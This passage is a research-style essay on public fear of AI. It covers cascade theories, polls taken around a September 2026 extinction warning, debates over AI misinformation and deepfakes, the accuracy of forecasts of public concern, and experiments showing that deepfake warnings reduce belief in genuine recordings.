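In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great public concern. In their account, news of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, officials and groups of friends. Each station chooses what to pass on and adds its own interpretation, which can strengthen or weaken the signal. People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have consequences, such as lost sales, lawsuits or new laws, which become news in turn.

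The Biden call shows how this could work for AI. One man made the recording with $1 worth of software. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant who had ordered it $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of 13 felony charges. Far more people must have read about the call, the fine and the charges than answered the call itself. The call had no known effect on the primary, so much of the interest came from what it suggested about the future.

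Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described the second process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples. Hearing others mention it makes examples easier to recall, so more people come to believe in the danger and mention it themselves. Some people who privately doubt it keep quiet because they don't want to seem ignorant or uncaring. Kuran and Sunstein also describe activists, journalists and politicians who start or feed these cascades on purpose.

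Repetition misleads people when they mistake one piece of evidence for several. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious, and believes that an expert is twice as likely to give a warning if it is serious as if it isn't. After k independent warnings, the odds that the danger is serious are

odds = (1/9) × 2ᵏ.

One warning raises the reader's estimate from 10% to 18%, and three independent warnings raise it to 47%. If three newspapers report the same expert's warning, the estimate should still be 18%, because the second and third reports add no new evidence. A reader who treats the reports as independent will wrongly reach 47%.

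Altay and Acerbi found in their surveys that people who were more worried about misinformation were also more willing to like and share alarming messages about it. Worry about misinformation can therefore spread much as misinformation does.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe a history that fits a cascade. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld its most capable GPT-2 models, partly because people might use them for misinformation. Similar warnings followed when Meta released LLaMA in 2023 and when AI image editing arrived on smartphones in 2024. Each time, the fear came with the new tool, before anyone had seen how people would use it. Photo retouching caused the same worry more than a century ago, and a 1912 US bill would have made it a crime to edit a photograph of someone without their consent.

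Both theories also explain how fear can shrink. Stations can weaken a signal, and people can repeat to each other that a real danger is nothing to worry about. Evidence that repetition made a fear grow doesn't show that the fear is exaggerated.

### September 2026 as a test

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill humanity. Two days later, the headline of IBTimes UK's *100 Million Views* (2026) put his audience at 100 million views. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who remained at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, lists CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios among the outlets that repeated Hubinger's estimate. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) reported that by September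 12, worries about AI had "reached a boil" in offices and at dinner tables.

Coverage surged within a few days, so September is a natural test of whether coverage moves opinion. Quinnipiac had asked Americans in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives, and it published a third set of answers on September 30.

| Quinnipiac poll | More harm | More good | No opinion |
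|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The share who expected more harm fell by two points between March and September. If both surveys had March's margin of error of 3.3 points, the true change could range from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three, so a large increase is very unlikely.

The large change came earlier, from April 2025 to March 2026, when the share expecting harm rose 11 points, the share answering "more good" fell four points and "no opinion" fell seven. Over the same period, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in the Quinnipiac University Poll. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* also links worsening opinion to AI's arrival in businesses and classrooms. Ordinary contact with AI at work and school is therefore a third possible cause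 of fear, besides misuse and news coverage. This fits poorly with Yan and colleagues' finding that personal use made no difference, but their questions about elections would not capture a worker's fear of losing a job.

The table does not rule out an effect from the September warnings, because its question was about daily life. Someone newly afraid of human extinction might still expect AI to help with email. Other questions from that month were closer to the subject of the warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey of September 18–21, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain.

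Even so, the fear of extinction was widespread before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The difference between that 53% and the two-thirds of September 2026 doesn't show the effect of the warnings, because respondents in 2025 rated how likely destruction was, while those in 2026 rated how large the risk was. Someone who thinks destruction is unlikely can still see a moderate risk of it.

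Comparing polls from different pollsters can even suggest a change in the wrong direction. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October, after a month of warnings about extinction, the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The drop is more likely to come from a difference between the two pollsters than from the warnings having reassured people.

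A before-and-after comparison with the same question, like Quinnipiac's, avoids that problem but can't separate the effect of coverage from everything else that changed after March. If the share expecting harm would otherwise have fallen by five points because people were finding AI more useful, coverage raised it by three. The poll can't rule this out. Quinnipiac says its September survey followed warnings about rogue AI agents, so events may have changed along with the coverage. A brief rise in mid-September could also have faded before the interviews.

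A better test would use a survey that was already running on September 8 and compare people interviewed just before the resignation with those interviewed just after. Little else changes in a few days, so a difference between the two groups would be much easier to attribute to the news.

What happened in September is evidence against a simple version of the cascade theory, in which any danger that gets enough attention soon makes people more pessimistic about AI in every respect. The warnings reached an enormous audience, but most people's judgment of AI in their own lives did not change. The effect of coverage seems to depend on how closely the survey question matches the news.

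### Are fears of AI misinformation overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case that they are in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). Their argument has three main premises:

1. False content was already cheap and plentiful, so a tool that makes more of it removes no real obstacle.
2. Demand for it is limited. Most people see little false content, and the few who want a lot can already find it.
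3. It is hard to change people's minds about politics, even with polished or personalized messages.

If all three are true, generative AI should add little to the harm that misinformation already does. Kapoor and Narayanan's 78 cases, which came a year later, broadly fit this prediction. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* similarly concluded from the academic literature that online misinformation had mattered less than its coverage would suggest. It also warned, however, that generative AI could change how people produce and spread misinformation.

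#### Supply

The first premise depends on attention being scarce. Suppose users of a platform give false posts a total of a million views a day, however many there are. If propagandists go from making 10,000 posts a day to 100,000, the average audience per post falls from 100 to 10, and people see no more false content than before.

The assumption that the total stays fixed is the weak point. It seems reasonable where rich campaigns have already saturated voters with messages, and Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may apply best to close, polarized races between parties with similar resources. It is less convincing for a town election, or for a language in which few people made propaganda before.

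*Generative Propaganda* disputes the explanation for why deepfakes are rare. It gives more weight to the legal and reputational risks of using them, and to whether a message suits its social setting, than to quality, cost or distribution. If deepfakes are rare because they offer no advantage over older methods, they should stay rare, but if consultants avoid them for fear of getting caught, they could become common wherever enforcement weakens, or among foreign governments and anonymous users who never had much to fear.

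#### Demand

Good evidence supports the second premise. *Evaluating the Fake News Problem at the Scale of the Information Ecosystem* (Allen et al., 2020) estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Grinberg et al., 2019) found that 1% of the users studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources.

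Both studies identified fake news by the website it came from. That worked well in 2016, but it would miss AI-generated videos that appear in a feed with no website attached, which is how many people now come across them.

A bigger problem is that the premise is about audiences, and some of the worst uses of AI don't need an audience. A fraudster may need to deceive only one person, such as the employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong who transferred about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. Sexual deepfakes hurt the person they depict even if every viewer knows they are fake. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days around New Year 2026.

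Kapoor and Narayanan accept that sexual deepfakes are a real danger, but they reasonably exclude them and scams because their essay is about political misinformation. Someone who tells a pollster that AI deepfakes are frightening may be thinking of fraud or of sexual images made from a daughter's school photographs. The small number of election deepfakes in Kapoor and Narayanan's count is no reason for that person to worry less.

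#### Persuasion

Political persuasion usually has little effect. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. A fake video probably can't change voters' choices either, given that professional campaigns with large budgets can't.

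Newer AI systems have weakened this premise more than the other two. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for an election candidate. Before the 2024 US election, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around ten points. These effects are large for politics, but the participants had agreed to the conversation. A campaign would still have to get millions of voters to talk to a chatbot, so distribution would remain difficult.

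Kapoor and Narayanan argue that crude fakes succeed because they tell people what they already believe, and that opponents will reject even a good fake. But nobody has much experience with fakes that opponents can't tell from the real thing. Readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung picked out AI images only 28% of the time in early 2025. Three earlier waves of alarm came to nothing, which is some reason to doubt the next one, but not a strong reason, because each concerned much weaker tools.

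A fake can also do harm without changing anyone's vote. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who studies deepfakes, told PolitiFact that deepfakes were apparently effective in 2024 at stirring up "partisan animus" and entrenching misleading impressions of candidates. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument applies less to supporters who become angrier than to opponents who change sides.

#### What nobody saw

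Another objection is that the record may be incomplete, even if the argument's logic is sound. Fakes in private messages and phone calls rarely reach a database, and the most convincing ones may never be detected.

Researchers could estimate part of what is missing by comparing lists, as ecologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one list has n₁ cases, a second has n₂, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

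N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

WIRED's tracker had 78 cases, and the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, listed 133 for the same elections. The overlap between the lists is unknown. If 50 cases appeared on both, the estimated total would be about 207. If only 20 did, it would be about 519. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but these two probably drew on much of the same news, which would make the estimate too low. It would also leave out fakes that nobody recognized. Still, it would show whether the known cases are most of the total or a small part of it.

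#### Whether the warnings worked

Misuse may also have been rare in 2024 because people had been afraid of it. IVN's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024), published while that year's primaries were still under way, predicted that public awareness, preparation by election officials and better detection would limit the damage. If that is what happened, the rarity of misuse does not prove that the warnings were exaggerated.

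There is some evidence that alarm about deepfakes helped prevent their misuse in the 2024 American election. Meta says that its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates and President Biden in the month before election day. The fine for the robocall that imitated Biden's voice may also have discouraged imitators. But many of the refused requests were probably jokes, and anyone who wanted such a picture could get one from Grok, which had far fewer restrictions. Rules against deceptive robocalls were also much older than the alarm about deepfakes.

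The objection also conflates warnings that prompt institutions to prepare with warnings that frighten the public. A warning that leads a company to add a filter, or an election office to prepare a response, can prevent harm without frightening the public. Even if such preparations worked, that would not show that they required four in five Americans to be worried.

Comparing countries is one way to test the idea. If warnings held misuse down, misuse should have been more common where officials and platforms did less to prepare. Cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by even more in Bangladesh than in the United States, which is not what one would expect if warnings had prevented misuse. But researchers are more likely to miss cases in countries with fewer fact-checkers, so this comparison can't settle the matter.

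## Whether public fear of AI can be forecast

Forecasters have tried to predict how many Americans will call AI or computers the country's biggest problem, and their forecasts for 2025 were far too high. A forecast of no change would have been much closer. This is only one question in one year, but very few forecasts of public fear of AI can be scored yet.

### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast of public fear of AI specifies a poll, the exact wording of the question, a date, and a rule for turning the published results into one number. The rule should also cover any changes the pollster makes to the poll. Without these details, a prediction that the public will panic about AI can hardly be proven wrong, because some poll will always seem to fit it.

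Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* shows how much detail a forecasting question needs. Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events, so its prices serve as rough probabilities. The question resolves to the average share of answers that Gallup classifies as "advancement of computers/technology" across the four latest monthly polls at the end of 2025. Averaging reduces noise but can obscure a late jump. If the share were 0.5% for three months and 8% in December, the question would resolve at 2.4%.

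The rule also covers the possibility that Gallup adds a category for AI. Without that provision, a surge of fear could look like a decline, because answers about AI would move to the new category and leave the technology category nearly empty. Manifold would add the two categories if no respondent could be in both, and otherwise take the larger one. Gallup lets people name more than one problem, so Manifold would more likely take the larger one. If 3% named technology and 3% named AI, the true total could be from 3% to 6%, but the question would resolve at 3%. Gallup had not added the category by September 2026.

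Another question in the same set of forecasts was harder to resolve. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas, but in April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system and dropped one area, persuasion. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) said that the forecasts on persuasion and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would both have to resolve as ambiguous. According to the research organization Epoch AI, by the end of the year the weapons forecast had resolved as a yes and only the persuasion forecast remained unresolved. People who had predicted that the weapons rating would not rise were therefore judged wrong under a system that did not exist when they made their forecasts.

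### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, whom it recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter. They were an unusual group. Epoch AI reports that 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

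All the questions were optional, and 317 people answered the one about Gallup's poll. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the top problem. The answer was 0.625%. The average for March to December 2024 had been 0.45%, so the two errors are:

- median forecast: 2 − 0.625 = 1.375 points too high
- no change: 0.625 − 0.45 = 0.175 points too low.

The forecasters' error was nearly eight times as large as the error from simply repeating the previous figure. An error of 0.175 points is about what chance alone would produce in four Gallup polls, so no forecast could have been expected to do much better.

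Other groups answered the same question and came closer. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, the combined forecast for *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* ended at 1.15%. Metaculus also ran a version in February 2025 for Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, where ten forecasters arrived at 1.24%.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Share naming technology | Error in points |
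|---|---|---|
| No change from March–December 2024 | 0.45% | 0.175 |
| Metaculus, main question | 1.15% | 0.525 |
| Metaculus, Harvard student team | 1.24% | 0.615 |
| AI Digest survey, median | 2% | 1.375 |

The comparison slightly favors the Metaculus forecasters over the survey, because they could see some of the 2025 results before finalizing their forecasts. Every group's forecast was still too high.

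The 0.625% figure is less exact than it looks because it depends on the value assigned to Gallup's asterisks. One month at 1% and three months with asterisks would average 0.625% if each asterisk counted as 0.5%, but 0.44% if each counted as 0.25%. A good rule would set that value in advance, although no reasonable value would have made a forecast of 2% accurate.

Some people who forecast more than 5% expected public attention to spike because AI would take jobs or worries about safety would grow. Epoch AI suspects that many others simply picked a round number such as 1% or 2% because they expected attention to grow but stay small.

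A small chance of a spike does not justify a high central forecast. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance of no change and a 20% chance that the figure will jump to 10%, the median outcome is still no change. The possible jump belongs in the upper end of the forecaster's range, which the survey also collected. Of the 111 people who gave a valid 80% range for this question, 73% included the right answer. That is close to the 80% expected, but they were all forecasting the same event, so it shows little about how well they judge uncertainty in general.

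Respondents to the same survey underestimated the AI industry's revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct one was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters overestimated public attention to AI even though they greatly underestimated AI revenue. If they had known the revenue figure in advance, many would probably have raised their forecasts of public attention and been even further off. Their mistake was to assume that people would start naming AI as a national problem as it spread.

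### Forecasts for 2026 and 2028

The most dramatic forecast still open is for January 2028. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) stood at 19.3% in August 2025 and 11.7% by July 2026. The number of forecasters shown fell from 136 to 96 over the same period, so some of the drop may come from people leaving the average rather than changing their minds. The July version lists arguments for a lower forecast, including that all technology issues together were still under 0.5% after three years of rapid progress in AI.

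Even a rise to 11.7% would be extraordinary. The share naming technology was 1% in Gallup's September 2026 poll, and it would have to double about every four and a half months to reach 11.7% in January 2028. Only two problems scored above 11.7% in the September poll, the government at 30% and the cost of living at 13%. Immigration was at 10%.

Other forecasts sound just as bold but have conditions that are easy to meet. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* listed a related market putting a 60% chance on AI ranking at least as high as abortion in Gallup's poll in 2028. Abortion and technology were both at 1% in September 2026, so AI could match abortion's rank without any increase in fear.

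The top-five market stood at 73% in April 2026. It depends on a different Gallup question, which asks people to rate the importance of each issue on a list. AI has a much better chance of ranking highly when people see it on a list. Manifold's rule also counts "issues related to the externalities of AI", such as job loss. If unemployment reached the top five in 2028, traders could dispute whether AI had caused it.

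Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for December 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's median for Gallup's technology category was 2%, with a one-in-five chance of more than 7% and at most a one-in-five chance of less than 1%. This seems to give low readings too little probability, because seven of Gallup's eleven readings from November 2025 to September 2026 were below 0.5%. Cotra also forecast that optimists about AI would outnumber pessimists by four points, about the same as in a recent poll by David Shor. Cotra called the Gallup measure awkward and would have preferred AI's median rank among issues, but knew of no regular poll that measured it.

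AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, this time with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the new survey covers public opinion as well as benchmarks and revenue. One question uses the last YouGov poll of the year on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. As Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* sets out, the score is

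net sentiment = % who say benefits outweigh drawbacks − % who say drawbacks outweigh benefits.

The latest value when the question opened was −11 points. In April 2026, Manifold's traders gave a 34% chance of a result below −20, a 27% chance of one between −20 and −10, and a 39% chance of a better one. In effect, they forecast little change, with a wide margin of error. Gallup's 2026 results suggest the final figure will be lower than −11.

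The rule for this forecasting question names Eli Lifland as judge and makes the result ambiguous if YouGov publishes no comparable poll in the second half of the year. Its one weakness is that it also accepts a poll question about whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. When YouGov asked that in January 2026 for *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 18% chose "neither positive nor negative". Switching from one wording to the other could move the score by several points even if opinion didn't change.

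A third Manifold question, *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*, has already resolved to no. In December 2025, traders gave a 33% chance that the share of Americans who say AI does more good than harm would rise from its previous 12%, but it fell to 9% in 2026. Traders also correctly favored no on Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2025, according to Gallup?*, where they put the chance of improvement at 44% in May 2025.

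A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower is better:

- 2025: (0.44 − 0)² = 0.19
- 2026: (0.33 − 0)² = 0.11.

Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the traders did somewhat better than that. Two questions are far too few to establish skill, and prices in such small markets can be odd. Gallup's technology category had been at or below 1% for months when, in December 2025, with at most a few weeks left, Manifold's traders gave it a 12% chance of reaching 2% that year and an 11% chance of reaching 5%.

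The 2026 market's rule also contradicted itself. It required more people to say "more good than harm" than in 2024, when 13% did, but defined that as "13% or higher", so a result of exactly 13% would have counted as both a yes and a no. The market also left out the larger change in opinion, an eight-point rise in the share who saw more harm. The "more good" share fell by three points.

### What a good forecast would use

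The best starting point is the last few readings. For salience that has worked well so far, and for concern it usually works. If someone had forecast each Pew survey on concern and excitement by repeating the one before, the errors in the share mainly concerned would have been 1, 14, 1, 1 and 2 points. Concern moves slowly for years, and then a forecast of no change fails badly in a year like 2023. A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate of how likely a jump is and how large it would be. In its simplest form:

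expected share = (1 − p) × b + p × h,

where b is the share without a shock, h is the share after one and p is the probability of a shock whose effect is still present on the day of the poll.

Gallup's past results give some idea of how many Americans might name AI as the country's top problem after an AI shock. FOX 29's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* notes that Gallup finished its February 2026 interviews before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. By April, 8% named war in the Middle East. If an AI shock had the same effect, a forecast of 11.7% for January 2028 would be too high even if the shock were certain. If 30% would name AI after a shock, as many as name the government, and 1% would name it otherwise, the probability of a shock would have to be 37% to justify that forecast.

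The share of people who name an event also depends on when the survey is taken. The share naming the war was back down to 3% in July 2026, then rose to 7% in September. If an AI disaster happened in early 2027, most people might no longer name it by the following January.

AI also competes with other problems for mentions in the poll. In September 2026, Gallup's categories added up to 133%, so people named an average of about one and a third problems, and one problem can't gain much unless others lose. On September 7, 2001, 39% named an economic problem. A month after the attacks of September 11, only 20% did, and the figure didn't return to 40% until February 2002. The drop isn't evidence that Americans had become happier with the economy. Similarly, few people might name AI after a serious AI incident if it happened during a war or a recession.

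Party politics could change this, because people often take up the issues that their party's leaders talk about. The Associated Press reported in its story on the October 2026 AP-NORC poll that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it. Even if one party made AI a main cause, the effect on the national figure would be limited. If a third of Americans support that party and one in ten of them start naming AI, the figure would rise by about three points. Saad found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) that Democrats rate most issues as more important than Republicans do, so a higher rating for AI among Democrats would not by itself show that their leaders had persuaded them.

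Better data would improve forecasts more than a better formula would. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that collects new survey answers about AI every day and publishes them openly. Such a system could detect a sudden change between Gallup's monthly polls. Issue rankings may also show changes that an open-ended question misses. In January 2026, the political polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, but AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

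### Whether job losses or an AI incident would change the figure

Fear of losing work to technology has already grown without much effect on salience. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. Gallup's technology category was at 1% that month.

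Actual job losses would be a larger shock, but people might not name AI as a problem when they happened. In the financial crisis, the share naming an economic problem rose from 38% in January 2008 to 86% in February 2009. Someone who loses a job to AI may well answer "the economy" too. A forecast of a surge in fear could then be right about how people feel but still fail because their survey answers don't mention AI.

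A deadly incident with an obvious link to AI seems more likely to raise the technology category itself, but it might have less effect than the war with Iran, since a war stays in the news for months and raises fuel prices. Warnings alone have had less effect. The technology category did not rise in September 2026, when attention to AI risk surged, although Gallup may have conducted some of its interviews before the news.

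Earlier technologies offer little direct evidence, because few have ever had their own category in this poll. The nearest comparisons are problems that people have heard warnings about for decades. In September 2026, 1% of respondents named the environment, including climate change, and less than 0.5% named guns. Less than 0.5% named diseases and viruses, six years after a pandemic closed much of the country. So even a huge shock may have almost no effect on people's answers in the long run. Forecasters seem to expect new technologies to stay low as well. In Metaculus' *By 2030, will at least 1% of Gallup respondents report* (2021), they gave a 6.5% chance that at least 1% of Americans would name a problem relating to space.

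These cases suggest that the best central forecast for AI in January 2028 is 1% or slightly more. There is a much smaller but real chance of 10% or above, which should be larger than it was for space because AI already affects most people's work and is changing quickly.

### A forecast of trust in real recordings

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of whether people will keep believing authentic media. Forecasting surveys tend to cover what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, experts and the public estimated when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person eight hours. The questions about public opinion concern AI itself, and the answers do not show whether someone would believe a real video.

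A testable question could read:

> In November 2027, when at least 2,000 US adults judge real news videos, what percentage of their answers will be "made or altered with AI"?

A named polling firm would show each person three real clips and three AI-made ones, in random order and without a warning. After each clip it would ask, "Is this a real recording, or was it made or altered with AI?" People could also answer "not sure". The forecasting question would resolve to the weighted percentage of "made or altered with AI" among all answers about real clips, with "not sure" included in the total. It would be void if the firm changed the wording or interviewed fewer than 2,000 people.

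The firm would have to run the same survey a year earlier to give forecasters a "no change" figure to beat. It should also publish the results for the AI-made clips, so that readers could distinguish a change in general disbelief from a change in people's ability to tell real clips from AI-made ones.

The choice of clips could matter more than the number of people. Suppose the share of viewers who reject a real clip has a standard deviation of 10 points across clips. With ten real clips chosen at random, the choice would add a standard error of 10/√10, or about 3.2 points, however many people took part. With 100 clips, it would add one point. The firm should draw each person's clips at random from a pool of at least 100 real ones, all with a known camera operator and original file, and choose the pool by the same method in both years.

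## How warnings about deepfakes change belief in authentic media

General warnings about deepfakes make people more suspicious of real recordings as well as fake ones, at least in the minutes after they read the warning. Training that shows people what a fake looks like can improve their judgment, though the training that worked best may also have reduced their belief in real images.

### Suspicion without better judgment

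Suppose people believe 80 of 100 real videos and 50 of 100 fakes. After a warning, they believe 65 of the real videos and 35 of the fakes. Anyone who counted only the fakes would call the warning a success, because people now reject 15 more of them. But they also reject 15 more real videos. A simple measure of discernment is

discernment = % of real items believed − % of fakes believed.

The gap between belief in real videos and belief in fake ones was 30 points both before and after the warning. People became more suspicious of videos in general but no better at telling which were real, a pattern of general disbelief.

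In a simple model, a viewer believes a video if it looks real enough to her. A warning can raise how real a video has to look, and then she becomes less likely to believe real and fake videos alike. Her discernment improves only if real and fake videos start to look more different to her, for example because she has learned to check the shadows.

Psychologists often separate the two changes with signal detection theory, which converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, written z:

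- discrimination = z(share of real items believed) − z(share of fakes believed)
- bias = half the sum of the same two values, with positive numbers meaning a tendency to believe.

In the example, bias drops from 0.42 to 0 and discrimination falls slightly, from 0.84 to 0.77. The warning therefore looks slightly worse by this method than by the 30-point gap, but either way suspicion rises a lot and judgment does not improve.

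### What a warning costs when fakes are rare

The same warning can do mostly harm, or as much good as harm, depending on how many fakes people come across. The table shows the warning's effects on 1,000 items.

| Fakes among the 1,000 items | Extra real items rejected | Extra fakes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148.5 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 75 | 75 |

When 10 of the items are fake, the warning leads people to disbelieve about 149 more real items and catch 1.5 more fakes. The warning would be worth it only if believing one fake did at least as much harm as rejecting 99 real items. That could be true of a phone call in which a daughter's voice asks for money, since believing a fake is expensive and calling her back is easy, but it is hard to imagine for the evening news.

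Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, give a formula for the chance that an item really is fake when someone thinks it is. If people reject a share f of fakes and a share r of real items, and a share π of all items are fake, then

chance that a rejected item is fake = fπ / (fπ + r(1 − π)).

If 10 of 1,000 items are fake, the chance that an item a viewer calls fake really is fake falls from 2.5% before the warning to 1.8% after it. If 500 are fake, the chance falls from 71% to 65%.

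### What general warnings did

Ternovski and colleagues tested a warning that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning did not say how common such videos were or how to recognize one, and it did not say that the clip below it was fake. It was an alarm, meaning here a message that stresses a danger without stating its limits.

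In the first experiment, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The 1,396 participants saw either the real recording or a deepfake version of it, with or without the warning. They then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to 3. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and suspicion of the real recording by 0.73 points. If the warning had helped people tell the two apart, the increase should have been larger for the deepfake. It was larger for the real recording, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

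Participants could not distinguish the two versions without the warning either. The fake may have been so good that even a more careful viewer would have found nothing to notice, in which case no warning could have helped people tell the versions apart. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that warnings reduce belief in real videos than that they never help people spot fakes.

The Mitt Romney experiment used a real clip from a 2002 debate in which he promised to protect abortion rights, an unusual position for his party. All 1,925 participants knew he was a Republican. The warning cut the share who said he had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points. Many warned participants therefore came away misinformed about his record even though they had watched accurate evidence of it.

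Another possible explanation for these results is that participants who saw a warning directly above a clip assumed it had been put there because of that clip. They would then have made a sensible guess about one odd video in a survey, without becoming any more distrustful of the news. Showing the warning and the clip in two separate surveys would test this.

Suspicion also rose much less for Romney (0.26 points) than for the unknown actor. The two clips differed in many ways, but familiarity may be part of the reason. In experiments reported in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants rejected 28% of genuine clips of unfamiliar people and 10% of genuine clips of familiar people. If warnings widen that gap, they will reduce belief in a bystander's phone video more than in a president's speech.

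Tulin and colleagues tested a warning that was separate from the news items people judged. In November 2023, they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and Midjourney could produce a false news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Others saw how the same tools could make a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes, and a control group saw no video. All participants then read eight news items, half of them real, and said whether each event had ever happened.

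The disinformation video raised the odds that a participant would call an item fake by 16%. Participants called roughly half of the items fake, so this amounts to about four percentage points, well below the ten-point effect in the Romney experiment. The increase was about the same for real and false items. The art video had a slightly smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But the two videos' effects were too close to tell apart, so it is unclear whether the talk of disinformation mattered or just the display of what AI can do.

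The evidence in *Echoes of Doubt* is weaker than its title suggests. The main analysis treated each participant's eight answers as if they came from eight people. Some people are more suspicious than others, so one person's answers tend to be similar, and ignoring this makes a result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated one bias score per person, the scores differed in the expected direction, from −0.07 without a video to −0.22 after the disinformation video. But differences of that size between the three groups would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

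### Telling people that a fake is present

A more specific warning is that the items people are about to see include a fake. Lewis and colleagues tested such a warning in a study of 1,093 people in Britain, using clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 34.1% of those who watched five real clips said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those who watched four real clips and a well-made deepfake.

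Another group watched the same four real clips and the deepfake after learning that at least one of the five was fake. Only 21.6% picked just the deepfake. The other 78.4% wrongly picked at least one real clip, and 45% of the group picked two or more clips. Among participants who picked a single clip, 39.3% chose the right one, about twice the rate expected from guessing, so they had some discernment but not much.

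The 21.6% is a better result than it appears, because someone who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only 12% of the time (0.65⁵). The experiment also doesn't show how much suspicion the warning added. The unwarned participants answered a vaguer question, so there is no baseline, and the phrase "at least one" probably encouraged people to choose several clips. Lewis and colleagues rightly call this part of their evidence suggestive.

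In the same study, participants who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 points more likely to report something odd, but not reliably better at noticing when a deepfake was there. This looks like general disbelief, although people who were already suspicious may be more likely to have read about deepfakes. In the Canadian experiment, by contrast, people who were unfamiliar with generative AI called more news fake. Knowing about the technology doesn't seem to consistently make people more or less suspicious.

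### Seeing a deepfake instead of a warning

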